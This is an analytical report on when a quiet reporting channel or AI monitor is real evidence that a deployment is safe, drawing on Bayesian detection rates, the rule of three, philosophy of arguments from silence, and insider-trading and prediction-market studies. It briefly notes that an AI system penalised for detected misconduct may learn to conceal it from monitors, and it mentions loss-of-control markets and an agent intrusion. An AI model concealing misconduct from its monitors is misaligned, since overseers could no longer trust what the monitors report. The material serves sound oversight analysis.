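# When a quiet monitoring channel is evidence that an AI deployment is safe

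## How silence can count as evidence

A company that deploys an AI system usually has several ways to learn about problems. Users can send complaints, employees can call a hotline, outside researchers can report flaws for a reward, and automated monitors can raise alerts about what the system writes or does. Suppose the system has run for three months and none of these channels has reported anything serious. The company may want to sell the system more widely, let it act with less supervision, or tell a regulator that it behaves well. The lack of serious reports is often the main evidence the company has, and it must decide how strong that evidence is.

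Logic textbooks class many arguments of the form "we have heard nothing, so nothing is wrong" as fallacies but allow exceptions, as Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) note in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. People rely on these exceptions in daily life. For example, a traveller who hears no announcement assumes that the train still leaves from the platform on the ticket, and is usually right.

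In this report, a quiet channel is any route for reports, trades, claims or alerts that has produced nothing serious over some period. Whether its silence is good evidence of safety depends mainly on its detection rate, which is the probability that, if a problem existed, the channel would produce a report or alert that somebody acts on. A train station that announces every platform change has a high detection rate, and one with a broken loudspeaker has a rate of zero, but when no platform has changed, passengers hear no announcement at either station.

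### Three kinds of quiet

"Nothing serious came in" can describe quite different records. The channel may have received nothing at all. It may have received only its usual minor items, such as a complaint about a rude answer or an alert about a harmless file deletion. Or it may have received far fewer items than usual.

Routine minor reports show that people know about the channel, the form loads, and somebody reads what arrives. If the record is blank, the channel may not be working. How suspicious a blank record is depends on how many reports a working channel would receive. If it would receive about three minor reports a quarter, arriving independently, a quarter with none would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If it would receive only one a year, most quarters would be blank anyway, so a blank quarter is very weak evidence that the channel has failed.

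A sharp fall in reports shows that something has changed. A hotline that normally takes twenty reports a quarter would take four or fewer by chance less than once in 50,000 quarters. The company may have fixed whatever people were complaining about, but staff may also have lost trust in the hotline, or a software update may have cut the feed. The company cannot tell which from the count alone, so it has to find out what else happened around the date the fall began.

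### The Bayesian rule

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these intuitions into arithmetic. Let p be the probability of a serious problem before anyone consults the channel, d the detection rate, and f the false alarm rate, meaning the probability that the channel raises an alert when nothing is wrong. If there is a problem, the channel stays silent with probability 1 − d. If there is none, it stays silent with probability 1 − f. The probability of a problem, given silence, is then

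p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

How much a silent quarter lowers the chance of a serious problem depends on the channels' detection rate. Suppose a hundred of a thousand deployments have a serious problem (p = 10%), and ignore false alarms for now. With a detection rate of 50%, the channels expose fifty of the hundred bad deployments. The other fifty are among the 950 silent ones, so a silent deployment has a 5.3% chance of having a problem. With a detection rate of 5%, ninety-five bad deployments remain among 995 silent ones, and the chance is 9.5%, barely below the original 10%. With a rate of 95%, only five remain among 905, and the chance drops to 0.55%.

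If a report would raise the probability of a problem, silence must lower it. This is because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the starting probability is a weighted average of the probability after a report and the probability after no report, so it lies between them. The decrease may be tiny, though. Yudkowsky stresses that when a cause seldom produces a visible sign, the absence of that sign is very weak evidence that the cause is absent.

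The likelihood ratio measures how much silence should change the odds of a problem. It is the probability of silence if there is a problem divided by the probability of silence if there is none, or (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them. With no false alarms, cutting the odds tenfold requires a detection rate of at least 90%, which is hard to reach in a process that involves frightened employees or overworked reviewers.

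False alarms weaken silence as evidence because they make a healthy deployment less likely to be silent. With a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, silence lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 5.5%, compared with 5.3% if there were no false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 30%, silence lowers it only to 7.4%, and once the two rates are equal, it stays at 10%. Silence can even raise the probability of a problem if the problem suppresses alerts that a healthy system would have produced, as when an intruder switches off the logging or a manager under suspicion discourages all complaints. If a channel raises some alert in 30% of healthy quarters but in only 5% of bad ones, a silent quarter raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 13%.

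A high false alarm rate can also indirectly lower the detection rate, which counts only alerts that somebody acts on. Reviewers who face many false alarms start to skim alerts and may then fail to act on a true one.

The same arithmetic shows that an absence of serious reports is more reassuring when minor reports are still coming in. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its hotline works, and that a working hotline would have an 80% detection rate for serious problems and receive about three minor reports a quarter. If minor reports came in but no serious ones did, the hotline works, and the chance of a serious problem falls from 10% to 2.2%. If nothing came in at all, the hotline is probably not working, and the chance of a serious problem falls only to 9.7%.

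### The detection chain

A detection rate is hard to guess as a single number, and people who try tend to think only of the step they know best. It is easier to estimate if you break it into the steps that must all succeed. The channel has to cover the activity where the problem occurs. A person or program has to notice the problem, and then has to report it. The report has to get through any filtering, such as a triage team, a spam rule or legal review, and then somebody has to act on it.

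Each step has its own probability of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, and the detection rate is the product of these probabilities. In an invented but not pessimistic example, coverage is 80%, and the chance of noticing a problem is 70%, of reporting it 60%, of the report surviving the filter 80%, and of someone acting on it 90%. The detection rate is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 24%. Although each step usually succeeds, the channel misses about three problems in four, and its silence would lower a 10% prior probability of a problem only to 7.8%. For five equally reliable steps to give a 95% detection rate, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

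The product can never exceed its weakest factor, so effort belongs there. A company that makes its monitor better at spotting problems but has it read only a tenth of the traffic still has a detection rate below 10%. The phrase "given that the earlier ones succeeded" also matters. Employees may report most of what they notice but keep quiet about the gravest problems, because reporting those could lose them their jobs. The average reporting rate, which mostly reflects minor problems, would then overstate how often they report the gravest ones.

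Companies often answer that they have several channels and all of them are quiet. This is much stronger evidence than one quiet channel if the channels fail for unrelated reasons, but they often fail for the same reason. Suppose three channels each detect 50% of serious problems. If they fail independently, all three miss a problem one time in eight, and their joint silence lowers the probability of a serious problem from the 10% prior to 1.4%. Now suppose that 40% of serious problems happen where no channel can detect them, for example in actions the system doesn't log, and that each channel independently catches five-sixths of the rest. Each channel still detects 50% of problems, but all three together miss about 40%. Their joint silence lowers the probability only to 4.3%, compared with 5.3% for a single channel. Adding a hundred more channels that read the same logs would leave it at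 4.3%.

National news agencies, for example, often rely on global agencies, which rely on their reporters in the field, as Pedersen and Kallestrup describe. When ten newspapers print nothing about an event, a reader may think that ten sources have looked and found nothing, when in fact all ten relied on one reporter who was in the wrong town.

Blind spots also persist over time. If a channel misses a problem in the first quarter because it does not cover that activity, it will miss it in the fourth for the same reason. A year of silence therefore counts as four quarters of evidence only if each quarter brought an independent chance of detection.

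### Counting clean trials

Many failures of AI systems are better described by a rate, such as the fraction of conversations that go badly wrong, than as problems a deployment either has or lacks. Doctors have long had to estimate the rate of complications they have not yet seen. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives the usual method, called the rule of three. After n independent trials with no event, one can be 95% confident that the event's rate is at most about 3/n.

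*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) sets out the derivation for surgeons. If the true rate is r, the chance of no event in one trial is 1 − r, and the chance of none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate compatible with a clean record, allowing a 5% chance of error, makes (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For n above 30, this rate is very close to 3/n. Even at n = 20, the rule gives 15%, compared with an exact answer of 14%. The number is three because, as with the blank quarter above, the chance of seeing no events when three are expected is about 5%.

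Eypasch and colleagues then applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. But the results were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the series. The researchers judged it premature to recommend an operation based on one such series.

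The surgeons' case is easier because nobody overlooks a death on the operating table, whereas a monitor reading an AI system's transcripts will miss some bad ones. If bad transcripts occur at a rate r and the monitor catches a share d of them, confirmed alerts occur at the rate r × d. The rule of three applies to that product, so after n transcripts with no confirmed alert, the upper bound on r is 3/(n × d). For one million transcripts, the bound is 6 per million if the monitor's detection rate is 50%, and 60 per million if it is 5%. Whether 6 per million is reassuring depends on the severity of the harm and the number of conversations. At that rate, a service that handles a hundred million conversations a month could have 600 bad ones every month.

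If nobody knows the detection rate, d, a quiet monitor puts no bound on how common misconduct is. The upper limit is calculated by dividing by d, so it rises to 100% as d shrinks. A million clean transcripts from a monitor that catches three bad cases in a million are compatible with misconduct in every one of them. Reading more transcripts with the same monitor won't reveal the detection rate, because clean transcripts don't show what the monitor missed. The rate has to come from another source, such as a known-problem test, in which someone plants a problem and waits to see whether it is reported, as companies can do with their own hotlines. The rate can also change after it is measured, since penalizing the misconduct that a monitor catches can teach an AI system to conceal it.

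The trials also have to come from the system whose safety is in question. When a developer replaces the model, connects it to new tools or opens it to a different group of users, the old transcripts come from what is in effect a different system. Suppose a new model has produced 10,000 clean transcripts under a monitor that catches half of all bad ones. Those transcripts alone give a bound of 600 per million, a hundred times looser than the old model's. Some of the old record carries over if the two models behave alike, but the company needs separate evidence that they do. The monitor's detection rate is also open to doubt, because it was measured on the old model's failures.

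It is easy to assume wrongly that transcripts are independent. A million transcripts from 200 business customers, each running one repetitive task, may be closer to 200 trials than to a million. If each customer's transcripts are either all fine or all bad, silence from even a perfect monitor can only bound the share of affected customers at 1.5%.

Statisticians have also criticised how people use the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes two problems. When someone combines several probabilities and takes the 95% bound for each, the pessimism compounds, and the result is far more cautious than the rule's stated 5% error. Comparisons can also go wrong when they mix methods. Suppose one model has no incidents in 10,000 sessions and another has one. The rule of three gives the first a bound of 3 per 10,000, while the plain estimate for the second is 1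 per 10,000, so a careless reader would conclude that the model with the clean record is three times as dangerous.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues instead for a full Bayesian treatment based on what people already know about the rate. Starting from professed ignorance works poorly because different ways of expressing it give different answers. After 1,000 clean trials, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, yields an expected rate of about 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to extreme rates, yields about 1 in 2,000. If earlier experience worth 10,000 trials pointed to a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same clean record would move the estimate only to 1 in 11,000, far below the rule's limit of 3 in 1,000. The paper advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative", since a deliberately high bound can mislead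 when used in a further calculation.

*The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, describes a test that had given no false positives in 13,000 uses. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate was at most 3 in 13,000. But the condition was so rare that even that small uncertainty meant the chance that a positive result was genuine could be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%. The first alert from an AI monitor that has never raised a false alarm would be hard to interpret for the same reason, if the misconduct it looks for is rare enough.

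These criticisms concern how to report a risk and weigh it in a decision. There is often little earlier experience with a system comparable to the AI being deployed, so the rule of three remains a useful check against treating zero incidents as zero risk. The rule is a poor substitute for a real estimate when one is available.

### Sober, McGrew and Goldberg

Philosophers disagree about this problem in ways that matter to anyone relying on a quiet channel. In a 2009 article, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober applied the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first made the observation more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the strength of the evidence. In Sober's central example, finding a fossil of a creature intermediate between two living species would support the view that they share an ancestor. Failing to find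 one therefore counts against that view, but very little, because fossils form so rarely that a gap is likely whether or not the species share an ancestor.

The law is comparative, so applying it requires naming the rival hypotheses. The Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", one of two cases that Duncan (2012) examines in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, shows why this is useful. A racehorse vanishes from its stable at night, and the guard dog does not bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. The silence was strong evidence against a stranger, because the dog would have barked at one, but it was no evidence against an insider. The stable owner would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the silence that the horse was safe. Similarly, when an AI deployer's monitor is built to spot outside attackers, its silence is evidence about outside attackers.

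Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* disputes the claim that absence counts as evidence when one would highly expect to find something. Researchers who study the deep past often appeal to absences, Brewer points out, although they seldom have high expectations of finding anything. Brewer argues that these appeals are warranted on pragmatic grounds, because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating the related assumptions. This objection succeeds against a rule with a threshold, but does much less damage to the likelihood version, in which the absence of a sign still counts for a little even if the sign was unlikely to appear. The practical suggestion is still useful, since an unexplained silence is a reason to check whether the channel works. But acting on a weak absence is riskier for a company widening a deployment, which exposes its users to harm,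 than for a geologist, who loses some research time if the absence misleads.

Applying Sober's law requires a value for the probability of silence if the problem is real, and Timothy McGrew's account of the argument from silence shows how to estimate it. Historians use this argument when they infer that an event did not happen because a writer who should have mentioned it did not. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) summarises McGrew's method as three questions. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is it that they recorded it? If they recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and came to historians' attention? The product of these three probabilities approximates the probability of having the evidence if the event happened. The longer chain above follows the same model. If each probability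 is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, it stays below 0.6.

Milstead extends the method to second-hand silence. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never mentions that Papias referred to them. For this argument to work, six conditions must hold, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each has a probability of 0.95, the argument raises a probability of 0.5 to almost 0.79. If each has a probability of 0.6, it barely raises it at all. Second-hand silence is common in large organisations. A board that has heard nothing from a safety team, which has heard nothing from a contractor, is in Cassels's position, because its confidence depends on one set of conditions for the contractor and another for the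 safety team.

McGrew's questions suit a historian studying a fixed text by a dead author. Sanford Goldberg's account, in the book *Relying on Others* (2010) and in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), deals with living sources that might still report. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, illustrates the account with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because she would have heard about it by now if it were true. Goldberg gives five conditions for such a belief to be reliable enough for knowledge: a source exists that is disposed to report such things, it reliably uncovers and publicises them, it has had enough time to do so, it has been silent, and a report would have reached the listener.

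Two of these conditions, time and reception, have no clear counterpart in McGrew's questions about the author, and time is especially important when a channel has been running for only a quarter. Suppose any serious problem would have existed since launch, and word of it would take six months on average to come out, with the same chance each day. After three months the detection rate is 39%, and silence lowers a 10% prior probability of a problem to 6.3%. After a year, with no improvement to the channel, the detection rate is 86%, and silence lowers the same prior to 1.5%.

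Goldberg's conditions also extend to machines. Pedersen and Kallestrup merge the first three into one and restate it in terms of tracking a fact and making evidence available, so that it fits sources that do not investigate or testify in the ordinary sense. They conclude that when a source covers a domain well enough, the absence of enough evidence to justify a belief is itself enough evidence to justify the opposite belief. The weakness is that a source can meet this standard by covering only a high proportion of the claims in the domain. A monitor could therefore be excellent at detecting nearly every kind of error but unable to detect deliberate deception, which might be the kind that worries the deployer.

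Bayruns García shows that a generally good source can fail badly on one subject. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, overhears a colleague describe how the police keep stopping Black drivers without cause. Like Victoria, Jim dismisses the claim because he thinks the newspapers would have covered it. The claim is true, but prejudice makes the papers less likely to uncover and print such stories, and the structure of the society makes the stories that do appear less likely to reach people like Jim. His newspaper arrives every morning full of sport and politics. This routine traffic is evidence that the paper is working, but not that it would report the police stops.

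Jim also dismisses a report he has heard, from his colleague. This mistake is easy to miss when the discussion is about silence. Catherine Hundleby's 2021 article *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* describes the reasoning that Goldberg defends as a way of closing an argument with very little exchange between the parties, and she observes that it serves to justify dismissing surprising claims. On a likelihood view, Jim has to weigh the newspaper's silence against his colleague's testimony. If the colleague is ten times as likely to tell the story when it is true as when it is false, and the newspaper's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, a 10% prior that the story is true rises to 51%. A company makes the same mistake when it answers an engineer's warning by pointing out that the official hotline has received nothing.

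Goldberg separates knowledge from justification, and this part of the account fits a deployer less well. Victoria can be justified in relying on her newspapers even during an hour when, unknown to her, they could not have reported a war, because her general picture of how news reaches her is sound. That seems fair for Victoria, but a deployer whose monitor has failed without warning may be just as reasonable and still release a dangerous system. For safety, the actual detection rate matters more than whether anyone was justified in assuming it. Past success is also weak support for that assumption. If one quarter in ten has a serious problem, a company that always infers safety from silence will be right nine times in ten even if its channel can't detect anything.

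None of the three accounts includes a source's motives as a separate quantity, although motives often determine whether the source reports anything. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, start from cases in which a person fails to deny an unflattering claim and listeners take the silence as an admission. In their model, a network of linked probabilities, silence results from a conflict between the source's motives. Silence can therefore suggest a problem instead of safety. If a vendor would gladly announce a clean safety record but declines to answer when a customer asks for it, the customer has some reason to worry.

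In practice, many of these probabilities will be guesses. In 1966 the philosopher John Lange tried to put the argument from silence into a valid deductive form and concluded that it needed a probabilistic one. He thought historians would have to go on relying on "their hunches" for the numbers. Milstead replies that they can still use a range, from the strongest to the weakest values that a reasonable person would grant. If a deployer can say only that the detection rate is between 5% and 50%, a silent quarter lowers a 10% risk to between 9.5% and 5.3%. The guess is good enough if the decision would be the same at both ends of that range. Otherwise, the company needs to measure the channel's detection rate before it relies on the silence.

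## Company insiders who stop trading

The stock market is one of the few places where researchers can see who stayed silent and what happened afterwards. In the United States, a company's insiders (its directors, senior officers and largest shareholders) must report their trades in its shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Investors watch these filings because insiders often learn how the business is doing before the public does. A purchase suggests that an insider expects the price to rise, and a sale suggests the opposite. On average, a year without any filings has been bad news, although it might look mildly reassuring because no insider is selling.

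### Why insiders with bad news do nothing

*Momentum and Insider Trading* (Ma, 2013) argues that an executive who knows the share price is going to fall sharply does best not to trade. After such a fall, shareholders and their lawyers often bring a class action under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, usually alleging that insiders knew the bad news and failed to disclose it promptly. Knowledge is hard to prove, but a large sale by the chief executive two months earlier is good evidence of it. Not selling weakens the allegation, and buying would lose money once the price fell.

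Executives receive much of their pay in shares and have ordinary reasons to sell some of them, such as buying a house. They are freer to sell when they expect no disaster, so a sale is weak evidence that the seller doesn't expect a collapse. In *The Sound of Silence*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested the resulting prediction that shares do worse after insiders have not traded than after insiders have sold.

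### Returns after a silent year

*Internet Appendix of The Sound of Silence* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) covers 227 monthly snapshots of the market between February 1992 and December 2010, averaging 3,895 companies each. In an average snapshot, insiders had been net sellers over the previous twelve months at 56.7% of companies and net buyers at 23.8%, and had not traded at the remaining 19.5%. The researchers then followed the shares over the next year.

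| Insider activity in the past 12 months | Return over the next year, above Treasury bills | Return compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| No trades | 7.4% | −2.7% |
| Very few shares traded | 10.4% | −0.9% |
| Net selling | 10.7% | +0.5% |
| Net buying | 11.6% | −0.2% |

"Similar companies" are those with a similar size and ratio of book value to market price. On either measure, silent companies returned a little over three percentage points less than companies whose insiders had sold. With a fuller adjustment for known sources of return, the gap is 4.25 points, in line with the 4.3% in *Listening to the Silence*, a Stevens News article from the university of one of the researchers. Silent companies still returned comfortably more than Treasury bills, so a silent year was a sign of somewhat lower average returns, though companies seldom collapsed.

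Insiders may also be inactive simply because they have no reason to trade, which limits what we can infer from their silence. Insiders at 74.1% of companies made no trades in a single month, so even if bad news always stopped insiders from trading, a silent month could multiply the probability of bad news by at most 1/0.741, or 1.35. Only 19.5% of companies are silent for a whole year, so a silent year could multiply it by up to about five.

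To separate informed silence from ordinary inactivity, Gao and colleagues looked at companies where insiders had traded only a tiny number of shares. These companies' raw returns were almost the same as those of companies with net selling. If silence were just the low end of a range of inactivity, their returns should have been almost as low as those of the silent companies. When returns are measured against those of similar companies, however, the barely active group falls between the silent and net-selling groups. Some of the silent companies' lower returns may therefore come from whatever makes insiders inactive in general, but most of the difference appears only when trading stops completely.

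Another innocent explanation is that insiders stop trading because their company's shares have slumped and they are waiting for a better price. Ma sorted shares by their returns over the previous six months and compared companies with and without insider trades. Companies without insider trades did worse both among the biggest recent losers and among the biggest recent winners, where insiders had no slump to wait out.

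If the legal explanation is right, silence should be worse news at companies that are more likely to be sued. The innocent explanations give no reason to expect this. Gao and colleagues ranked companies by lawsuit risk, estimated from industry, size, sales growth and the past behaviour of the shares. In the riskiest third, silent companies returned 5.0 percentage points less over the next year than companies with net selling, compared with 2.1 points less in the safest third.

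### Two changes in the law

Companies at high risk of a lawsuit differ from others in many ways, so *The Sound of Silence* also uses two new laws that changed the risk. The first, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, required shareholders who sued to state facts giving strong grounds to infer that the defendants had acted knowingly or recklessly. This made records of insider sales more useful to shareholders. Before the act, silent companies' returns over a year were 4.0 percentage points lower than those of companies with net insider selling, adjusted for size, valuation and past returns. After the act, they were 5.4 points lower. However, the act applied to the whole country at once, so other market changes in the mid-1990s could have contributed to the wider gap.

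The second change is better evidence, because it happened in different states at different times and lowered insiders' legal risk instead of raising it. Twenty-three states adopted universal demand laws, under which shareholders must ask the board to act before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Boards rarely agree to have their own members sued, so these lawsuits became harder to bring. The gap after a silent year was 5.3 points where no such law applied, but only 1.6 points where one did. Silence became much weaker evidence of trouble because insiders had less to fear from selling.

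If fear of lawsuits had been holding insiders back, they should also have sold more on bad news once the universal demand laws reduced the threat. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that after the laws, insiders sold more before disappointing earnings announcements and their trades, especially sales, became more profitable. The effect was stronger at smaller companies and at those that large institutional investors watched less closely. However, Gao and colleagues detected no change due to the laws in returns after a month of net selling. They classified whole companies by the direction of net trading, which may be too coarse to detect a change in the timing of particular sales.

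Together, these results show that silence can be evidence that something is wrong, with a likelihood ratio above 1, when the people who know have something to lose by speaking.

### Small falls, crashes and takeovers

Insiders seem to stay silent especially before large falls. Gao and colleagues compared modest declines in a company's share price with crashes, meaning monthly returns more than 3.1 standard deviations below the company's recent average. Insider selling over the past year predicted a modest decline in the following month but not a crash. A silent year did not predict a modest decline, but the odds of a crash were about 15% higher after one. This fits the legal explanation, because a small fall rarely leads to a lawsuit and an insider can sell ahead of it fairly safely. However, the crash result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in some versions of the test.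 The evidence that silence predicts class actions is stronger. The odds of one in the following month were 39% higher at companies whose insiders had been silent, or 46% higher after adjusting for trading volume.

Even taken at face value, 15% is a small increase. A company with a 1% chance of a crash next month would have a chance of about 1.15% if its insiders had been silent. But insider filings carried some information about small problems and apparently none about the worst ones, for which the penalty for trading was highest. This is a reason to doubt that a channel's routine traffic shows whether it would carry warnings of serious problems.

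Insiders can also trade less before good news. Gao and colleagues tracked 4,267 companies that became takeover targets between 1992 and 2010. A year before the announcement, insiders were net buyers at 8.7% of these companies in a given month. In the month before it, when buying would have been most profitable, the share was 3.5%. Net selling also fell, from 19.7% to 10.4%. The shares then rose by an average of 25% in the month of the announcement. Buying ahead of a secret takeover is a standard example of illegal insider trading, and many companies forbid it while talks are under way. An observer who noticed only that insiders were trading less would have had reason to think that something was happening, but would have needed other evidence to tell whether it was good or bad.

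### Sales that peak too early

Marin and Olivier (2008), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, had already found a related pattern by working backwards from large price movements in individual shares. Insiders' purchases peak in the month before a large jump, as expected if they are acting on good news. Their sales peak many months before a large drop, so by the time of the crash, the sales that might have warned of it are old and the insiders have gone quiet. This timing distinguishes informed silence from ordinary inactivity. If insiders simply had no reason to trade, the timing of their silence would not depend on a future crash, and they would not behave so differently before a jump.

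Marin and Olivier attribute the pattern to limits on trading and consider fear of prosecution as a rival explanation. An insider can sell only so many shares, because US law bars insiders from betting against their own company and many have to keep a minimum stake. Once they reach that limit, they can't sell more if the news gets worse. Outsiders who see a sale learn that the news is somewhat bad, but if they see no sale, they can't rule out that it is much worse. In the model, rational investors may therefore react more strongly to an absence of sales than to sales.

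Both explanations probably apply. The legal one seems to matter a great deal, because the penalty for silence shrank by about two-thirds under the universal demand laws, even though those laws didn't change how many shares insiders had to sell.

### Pessimists who cannot trade

Outside investors with bad news can be silent too, and their silence is harder to see. Most investors who think a share is overpriced can only sell what they already own. To sell more, they would have to sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally for less. Many funds are not allowed to sell short, and others find it too expensive. Hong and Stein (2003), in *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes*, modelled how such limits affect prices.

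Suppose optimistic investors think a share is worth $100. A group of pessimists has found signs of trouble and thinks it is worth $60, but they own no shares and can't sell short, so they stay out of the market and the price is $100. The price would be the same if their estimate were $95 or $20, so it doesn't reflect what they know. Then some of the optimists change their minds and sell. If the pessimists thought the share was worth $95, they would start buying at that price. When the price falls to $90 and then $80 and they still haven't bought, everyone else learns that their estimate must be lower still. The remaining optimists lower their own estimates, and the price falls further than the original change of mind would justify.

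So bad news that had built up unseen comes out during the fall. Hong and Stein use this to explain why large price movements often occur without important news, and why prices fall sharply more often than they rise sharply. They also predict that this asymmetry will be greatest when trading volume is high. That prediction is a better test of the model, because other theories can also explain the first two facts.

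A calm price before such a crash is an example of poor coverage. An observer can at least tell from the SEC's records that an insider has not traded. But nobody records which pessimists would have sold short if they could, and an observer can't distinguish them from people with no opinion.

### When silence gives the news away

In all these cases, something stops informed people from speaking. Economists have also studied people who are free to speak or stay silent, such as a seller who can show a buyer the results of an inspection. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that in this situation the buyer can fully infer the bad news from the seller's silence.

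Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $10, $20 or $30. The seller knows which, can prove it at no cost and can't fake the proof. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $20. A seller with a $30 product would then earn more by proving its value. Buyers know this, so they conclude that a silent seller's product is worth $10 or $20 and offer $15. Now a seller with a $20 product earns more by proving its value too. Buyers therefore conclude that a silent seller's product is worth $10, and they pay only that.

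This unravelling, as economists call it, happens only if buyers are sure that the seller has something to show. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. Suppose half of all sellers never had the product inspected and can't prove that they didn't. Out of every six sellers, three know nothing and have products worth $20 on average, one is hiding a $10 product, and two show their results. The four silent sellers' products are worth an average of (3 × $20 + 1 × $10)/4, or $17.50, so that is what buyers pay. A seller with a $20 product still shows the result, but one with a $10 product stays silent and gets $7.50 more than the product is worth.

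Silence is more informative when fewer people have an innocent reason for it. If only one seller in ten had no inspection, the price after silence would drop to $12.50. If nine in ten had none, the price would be about $19.60, and silence would reveal almost nothing. Anyone interpreting silence therefore needs to know whether the silent party looked for problems.

### How people respond to silence

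The theory also assumes that listeners draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender could disclose private information to a receiver, who had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct.

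Such leniency rewards silence. If buyers in the example paid a silent seller $20, as though silence were uninformative, the seller of a $10 product would gain $10 by hiding its quality, and the seller of a $20 product would have no reason to disclose that product's quality.

Investors appear to make the same mistake. Insiders' trades become public within days, so anyone can see when there have been none. If investors fully allowed for the silence, the price would fall as the silence lengthened, and later returns would be normal. Yet silent companies did worse over the following year, and Ma found that they still did worse than companies with insider trades in the second to fifth years. Limits on short selling may explain part of this, since an investor who understands the silence may have no cheap way to bet against the shares.

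The receivers in the experiment were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be more sceptical if they repeatedly find out what was withheld. Investors eventually get feedback from the share price, but a company that relies on a quiet reporting channel may never find out which quiet quarters had unreported problems, so it has much less chance to learn.

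## Prediction markets with few traders

A prediction market is about a single event, whereas a share price depends on everything that affects a company and so reveals little about any one danger. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if, for example, a serious AI incident happens by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain by buying below 20 cents or selling above it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody sees enough profit in another trade. Observers then treat a price of 12 cents as a probability of about 12%.

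People now bet large sums on prediction markets. Between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, the site Polymarket settled 435,672 markets on which traders had wagered $54.4 billion (ACDC, *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, 2026). Its rival Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, 2026).

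A low price is reassuring only if someone who learned of a problem would have pushed the price up. In a thin market, with few traders or little money, nobody may do so. Some sites use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase or sale. The organiser chooses the starting price, so if nobody trades, the price is still just the organiser's guess.

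### Markets on AI incidents

Manifold, a site where people bet a play currency called mana (Ṁ), has hosted several contracts on AI incidents. The table lists three. The amounts for the first cover all its deadlines, which run to 2030.

| Incident | Date of price | Traders | Amount traded | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2025 | April 2025 | 70 | Ṁ3,843 | 15% |
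| | July 2025 | 70 | Ṁ3,945 | 15% |
| | October 2025 | 71 | Ṁ5,068 | 8% |
| Loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 | April 2026 | 23 | Ṁ2,900 | 22% |
| | May 2026 | 26 | Ṁ3,000 | 25% |
| Large company seriously damaged by its own AI agent in 2026 | 2026 | 7 | Ṁ922 | 21% |

The first contract, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, shows how a price can go stale. In July, the price for every deadline was the same as in April. If no such incident had happened by then, the prices should have fallen, since a steady monthly risk that gives 15% in April gives only about 10% in July. By October, when the contract had one more trader, the price had dropped to 8%.

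The other two questions, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* and *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, both on Manifold, attracted even fewer traders. A market with seven traders may include nobody who knows anything about the companies involved.

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi seems to have had a suitable real-money market on a serious AI safety incident in 2025 or 2026. The AI contracts on Polymarket that the data site Struct listed in spring 2026 were mostly about which company would have the best model, how big companies would become, and what laws would pass. A contract on whether prosecutors would charge an AI with a crime was slightly more relevant, but it had drawn $38,000 in total and nothing in the previous 24 hours, according to Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?*. Struct's *AI industry downturn by December 31, 2026* records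 about $1 million from 1,849 traders for a contract on a financial slump in the industry.

Without such a market, nobody can compare prices before and after a known failure, which would be the most useful check. The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents is the obvious failure to use, but the Manifold prices above all predate it. The loss-of-control contract also requires over $100 million in damage, so its price could have stayed flat after the intrusion simply because traders expected the damage to be smaller.

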